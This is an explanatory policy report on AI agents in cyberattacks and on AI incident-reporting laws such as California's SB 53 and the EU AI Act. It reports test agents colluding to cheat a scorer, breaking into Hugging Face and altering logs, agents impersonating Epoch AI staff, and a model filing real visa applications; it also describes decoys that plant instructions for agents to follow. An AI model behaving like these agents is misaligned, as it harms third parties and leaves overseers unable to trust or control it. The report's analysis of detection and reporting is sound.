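The crawl figure comes from ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which cautions that some of the dashboards belong to researchers and security teams doing authorised tests. All three counts may therefore include lawful users, and they miss attackers who hide their copies behind a firewall. They are better evidence of the software's spread than of the number of attackers using it.

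Such software is also hard to withdraw. The developer took down the original code on 8 October, but 7,596 of the 8,427 dashboards in the crawl data (90%) first appeared after that. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that archived copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available.

Check Point's researchers learned more from ten badly configured copies whose databases they could open. These were only 0.4% of the systems they found, and their operators were probably more careless than other attackers. But an attacker's own records are among the few sources that could show what an agent did when no provider received its prompts.

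Police can obtain records of attackers' agents by seizing computers. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) describes the arrest of seven people in South Korea over attacks, most of them using ARTEX, on more than 90 organisations. In another South Korean case, an attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code agents against three banks. Anthropic might hold part of the record in a mixed case like this.

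Reports of such attacks can also mistake attempts for successes. Infosecurity Magazine writes that an October attack through the backup service ConnectWise enabled access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. But iAfrica writes that the attackers attempted to reach that many, and that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 as compromised. Because agents make attacks easier to attempt, the number of organisations attacked may grow much faster than the number harmed.

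### Decoys that look for agents

Defenders can also set traps. The UK NCSC's advice, listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, includes placing tripwires where no legitimate user would go. These could give early warning of an agent and waste its time. A decoy server is a whole machine that works the same way. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so nearly every visitor is either scanning the internet or looking for a way in.

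Most such visitors are ordinary scripts, so a decoy needs a way to tell agents from scripts. It can display a written instruction that a language model might follow and a simple script would ignore. It can also time the visitor's responses, since a model is usually slower than a script and faster than a person. Neither test is certain; for example, a person might follow the instruction out of curiosity, and a well-designed agent might ignore it.

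Agents may be a tiny share of visitors, so even a low false-positive rate can make the count badly wrong. Suppose a decoy receives a million visits, 100 of them from agents, and uses a test that recognises 90% of agents but wrongly flags 0.1% of other visitors. The test would flag 90 agents and about 1,000 others, so only about 8% of flagged visitors would be agents. If the decoy instead flagged only visitors that two independent tests, each with these error rates, both identified as agents, it would flag 81 agents and about one other visitor. Real tests are unlikely to be fully independent, because a visitor who behaves oddly on one may do so on the other.

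Decoys also record a skewed sample of attackers, because they attract those who search the internet for any weak machine and miss those who choose a particular target, such as a bank. A decoy can provide evidence that agents are attacking, but it can't measure agents' share of all attacks.

A decoy could also contain a canary, the planted text that *Who Owns This Agent* proposes for tracing an agent to an account. The method would fail if the attacker ran the model privately, and would lead to the wrong account if they used a stolen key.

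### Attackers who take over the target's own agent

Attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Investigators identified a suspect unusually quickly. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that two cryptocurrency-tracing companies attributed the theft to a North Korean group within a day, and the FBI did the same on 31 October. North Korea has denied responsibility.

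AI's role is much less clear. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises Binance's initial incident report. The attackers infected an employee's computer through a fake recruitment process in September. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two other engineers' devices, and they took the money nine days later.

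According to HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*, Binance did not specify what the tool was or how the attackers used it. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the tool, while Binance refers to "compromised internal AI tooling". The attackers may have given instructions to an agent that could act on engineers' computers. They may instead have exploited an ordinary software fault in a product that contained AI, or found passwords stored in it. Only the first would be hijacking an agent in the full sense.

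Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. This seems right based on the published facts, since the fake interviews and malicious downloads would work against a company that uses no AI. Describing the whole theft as the work of an agent would be misleading.

Binance can settle the matter more easily than most victims because the tool was its own. If it kept an activity log, it could find out which instructions the tool received, whose account they came from, and what the tool did next. It also had nine days before the theft to notice something was wrong, but the log might have looked normal because the attackers were working from an employee's computer. ITPro reports that outside security companies will review the investigation, and they could answer these questions without publishing anything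 that would help another thief.

### From more attacks to more agents

A rise in cyberattacks soon after a tool like ARTEX appears does not establish that agents caused it. Japan had a particularly sharp increase. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but this suspicion is much weaker evidence than a finding about each case would be.

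The number of reports can also rise faster than the number of attacks. If attackers break into one supplier, each of its customers may have to file a report, so an incident the size of the ConnectWise attack could produce 162 reports or more. Reports may also rise because news coverage prompts companies to look for breaches they would previously have missed, or because criminals share a tool that uses no model.

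The timing of the increase in Japan fits the spread of agents. The FBI says ARTEX has been used maliciously since at least August, and the UK agency's warning is based partly on incidents that organisations attributed to such frameworks. Agents are a plausible cause of some of the increase, but neither the totals nor the official warnings show how much. According to ThreatRoundup, the FBI's notice of 5 December named no victims and gave no number of incidents.

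### Evidence that would establish an agent's part

People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to the FBI. Investigators therefore need to know which steps an agent took, as well as whether the attacker had one. Some kinds of evidence are much better for this than others:

| Evidence | What it would support | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast or constant requests | Software carried out this part of the attack | Ordinary scripts are also fast |
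| An agent framework on the machine that launched the attack | The attacker had an agent available | The attacker may not have used it on this target |
| A response to text that only a language model or a person would understand | A model probably read the text, if the response was too fast for a person | The model may have had no say in the attacker's next step |
| A provider's prompts and replies, matched by time to the target's logs | The model requested particular actions | The account may belong to someone whose key was stolen |
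| The agent's activity log, matched to the target's logs | The agent chose some steps and a person ordered others | The attacker may have altered the log |

The last two kinds of evidence are the strongest, because they connect a model's output to an effect on the target. Neither is enough by itself, since the model may have falsely reported success, and investigators can rarely tell from the target's logs alone why a command arrived. Identifying the person responsible takes further evidence, such as payments, seized devices or the owner of a rented server.

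To find out how much of a rise is due to agents, a regulator could investigate a random sample of breaches and classify each one by this standard. Suppose Japan's regulator examined 100 of the 830 reports and found good evidence of an agent in 30, good evidence that no agent was involved in 20, and too little evidence to tell in the other 50. The share involving agents would be between 30% and 80%, before allowing for sampling error. The range would be wide mostly because of missing logs, so examining more reports would do little to narrow it. The regulator would also need to group reports that came from the same intrusion and examine some breaches from the spring for comparison.

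## Do reporting laws reach those who build and run agents?

Japan's regulator has hundreds of breaches to examine because companies there must report them. California's SB 53, Article 73 of the EU AI Act and New York's RAISE Act require similar reports for some AI failures. But the two American laws apply only to companies that train the largest models, and Article 73 applies only to AI for certain sensitive uses. None of the three requires most people who build or run agents to report anything. According to state officials, SB 53 did not even require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into another company in July 2026.

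### Who must report, and how fast

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips that each did 400 trillion useful operations a second would need over nine months to reach that number, so a typical agent developer is nowhere near it. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

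- Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

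Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill gives the threshold as more than 100 deaths.

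The developer must report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a short description, and say whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

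SB 53 sets penalties for failing to report only for large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that trains a frontier model before it earns that much must also file reports, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

Whether the European law applies depends on what the AI is for, not on how much computing went into it. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Sidhu and colleagues quote the law's definition of a "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. As in California, most near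 misses don't have to be reported.

New York's legislators first wrote their own definition of a safety incident, then replaced it with California's. The deadline is shorter, at 72 hours.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 73 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Frontier developers, mainly large ones |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | The national authority where the incident happened | The state |
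| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours for imminent danger to life or health | 10 days for a death, 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure | None comparable |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | Originally 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The European date in the table may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This would in practice postpone the reports too, because Article 73 requires them only for high-risk systems.

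The EU Act separately requires companies that train the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

### One leak and three developers

Suppose an agent that screens job applicants sends 5,000 people's files to a stranger. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is far below $1 billion. The duty to report depends on who built the agent and where they sell it, assuming that Article 73 is in force:

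| Who built the agent | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier laboratory | No report, because the harm is too small | Report within 15 days, if the leak broke laws that protect fundamental rights |
| A ten-person firm, using the laboratory's model | No report, because the firm trained no frontier model | The same duty as the laboratory |
| A volunteer, who published a free harness that an employer then used for hiring | No report | Probably none from the volunteer, but the employer may take on a provider's duties |

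Data protection law may still require a report. In the EU, an organisation generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a leak of personal data, but that report need not describe the agent or its permissions.

If the ten-person firm's agent caused a death, the firm's model provider might have to report it in California. SB 53 covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier model, whether or not the developer built the agent. But the time limit for reporting starts only when the provider discovers the incident, and providers often can't see what a customer's agent did after its last request to the model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If the firm's harness was the main cause, the provider could argue that it had nothing to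 report.

The firm would probably not become a frontier developer by adapting the model. Developers must count the computing they spend on later training toward the threshold, but a small firm might use 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of that amount.

The largest gap is in reporting on agents that run on smaller open-weight models. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about models below its threshold. The EU Act excludes personal use, so someone who runs OpenClaw at home is not a deployer. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration that models anyone can run locally could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. If criminals released one, its victims might report the attack, but probably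 no AI company would have to.

Companies that test agents can also fall outside the rules. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October test in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents tried to break into Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published accounts, although nobody required them to.

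### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found in the agents' records. From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents shared ways to cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had not released.

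*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California officials, the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. The law does not exempt testing as such, since it calls for developers to state whether an incident involved internal use. The obstacle was the severity of the harm, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in is not known to have caused any of these.

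The fourth kind, deception by a model, is harder to judge. METR and Redwood found that agents had tried to hide their cheating and alter logs, though they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. A regulator could argue that the agents were trying to get around monitoring, but would also have to show that this materially raised the risk of catastrophe, which would be hard when the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

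New York's law would not have helped, because it was not yet in force and it uses the same definition. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation.

The public would have learned little about the main model from SB 53's other requirements. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a frontier model, and OpenAI had not deployed this one. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are confidential.

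### An investigation on agreed terms

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with its staff. The investigators took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration related to the attack. They did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

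The data also came almost entirely from one week, 7 to 13 July. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May, and it also said that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. OpenAI published a separate report, which the investigators had not seen in advance and did not try to confirm.

The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week and the reasons they wrote down. It helps little in deciding whether OpenAI was careless, because it did not cover the safeguards. GovAI argues that the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered, while Greenblatt calls OpenAI's cooperation an "excellent precedent". Both assessments are reasonable, because the investigators saw records that outsiders seldom see, but only within limits OpenAI had agreed to.

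Evaluators also depend on companies for future access, while a state investigator with legal powers would not need their permission. At a California Senate hearing in October, METR's Rif Saurous said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, as quoted in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### Incidents that came out later

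More cases emerged over the following months, mostly because companies chose to disclose them. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was also introducing a process for staff to report problems internally. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

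A White House task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. But the incident practices that three federal agencies published that month are voluntary, and no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly (KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has worked constructively with the attorney general.

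The figure of 80 comes from one side of a lawsuit, and it is unclear what counted as losing control. But it suggests how much a state can miss if it relies on mandatory reports of catastrophes. Even with subpoenas, the state did not get everything it wanted. The complaint describes what it received as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages, as quoted in Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

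The state sued under broader laws than SB 53, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance. It is asking the court to impose penalties and make OpenAI change its practices. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, quotes Bonta's claim that the break-in "was entirely foreseeable". If Bonta wins, companies will have a stronger reason to prevent break-ins but will not necessarily have to report them.

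### Proposals to widen the rules

In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would address a weakness in the law, because a company that must report only what it discovers has a reason not to look. KPBS reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

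In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of whether to add "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack" to the state's definition. That category could be considerably wider than the conduct OpenAI described:

| Event | SB 53 today | The conduct OpenAI described | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's model files visa applications on a live website | No | Probably not | Probably |
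| Andrew's OpenClaw agent cancels a stranger's gym booking | No | No | Perhaps, depending on the wording |

Even with a wider definition, Andrew would not have to report the cancelled booking unless legislators also changed who must report. Anthropic, whose model the agent used, might have to report it, but only if it found out.

Newsom's four experts published their recommendations on 18 November. According to CalMatters, they want the state to expand incident reporting and shorten the 15-day deadline to 48 hours. They also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would reduce the pressure Saurous described. They further suggest extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which could matter because SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement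 depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Other new laws concern audits. Newsom signed two in September, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. Although the headline says the laws require audits, the article does not mention a duty for every developer to hire an auditor. Illinois went further with SB 315, the first law in the United States to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor could find incidents a company missed or failed to report, but only at companies the law covers.

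Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an international declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the declaration sets no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Shared alerts could help other companies fix the same weakness, and are more likely to do so than California's confidential reports. But companies that keep an incident to themselves would face no penalty.

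*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published the next day, defends SB 53 as a first step that gives governments evidence for later rules. It also urges California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case supports that advice but weakens the claim that SB 53, as it stands, will supply the evidence. Tino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

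### How far to extend the duty

California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms. SB 53 requires four pieces of information in a report, which a ten-person firm could probably provide in an hour, but finding the incident takes much longer. If the firm's agent handles 2,000 requests a day and an employee checks 1% of them at three minutes each, the checks take an hour a day, or about an eighth of a full-time job, and still have a 99% chance of missing any given mistake. Such a firm could meet a duty to report known harm, but it might not be able to search for every incident.

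A volunteer who publishes a harness usually has no record of what other people's agents do, so a duty to report would produce very little information. A duty to monitor would be worse, because the volunteer would have to add software that sends them information about users' private activity.

The business that deploys an agent is usually better placed to report, since it knows what the agent was for and is likely to hear from people the agent harmed. California could require businesses to report serious actual harm from their agents, whichever model the agents use, and require model providers to report dangerous behaviour they detect in customers' agents. Volunteers and home users could report voluntarily. SB 53 already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services may ignore these reports.

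The definition of serious harm would need a threshold that excludes minor mistakes. If 100,000 businesses each reported one mistake a year, the state would receive about 274 reports a day, and important cases could wait weeks for a reader. The experts' plan is also unclear about small firms. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes baseline standards for "all AI companies", but CalMatters notes that the recommendations deal only with catastrophic risk. A ten-person firm's refund agent is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so the firm could have to meet new standards without having to report the agent's most likely failures.

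### What a year of reports could show

Starting on 1 January 2027, California must produce an annual summary of critical safety incidents. The number of reports filed so far does not appear to be public. The summary will contain only anonymous, combined information, and because there are so few frontier developers, the state may have to leave out details that would identify one.

A total of zero could mean that companies had no critical incidents, didn't notice the ones they had, or didn't report them. The total could also be zero in a year that included the Hugging Face break-in and dozens of other losses of control.

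A wider definition would produce more reports, but comparing companies by their number of reports could still be unfair. Suppose two companies each have 50 incidents in a year. One detects 80% of them and files 40 reports, while the other detects 10% and files 5. The more careful company would look eight times as dangerous. A common monitoring standard would reduce this problem.

The state could use the present form to calculate what share of incidents happened during internal use, before the public could buy the product. It could also estimate how long incidents go unnoticed. For example, if an incident took place on 1 March and the company reported it 50 days later, on 20 April, a company that met the 15-day deadline must have taken at least 35 days to discover it.

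To explain an agent's failure, the form would need a few more questions, including which harness and tools the agent used, what permissions it had, whether a person approved the action, and who noticed the problem. California's legislators return on 7 December and could add these questions when they consider the wider definition.
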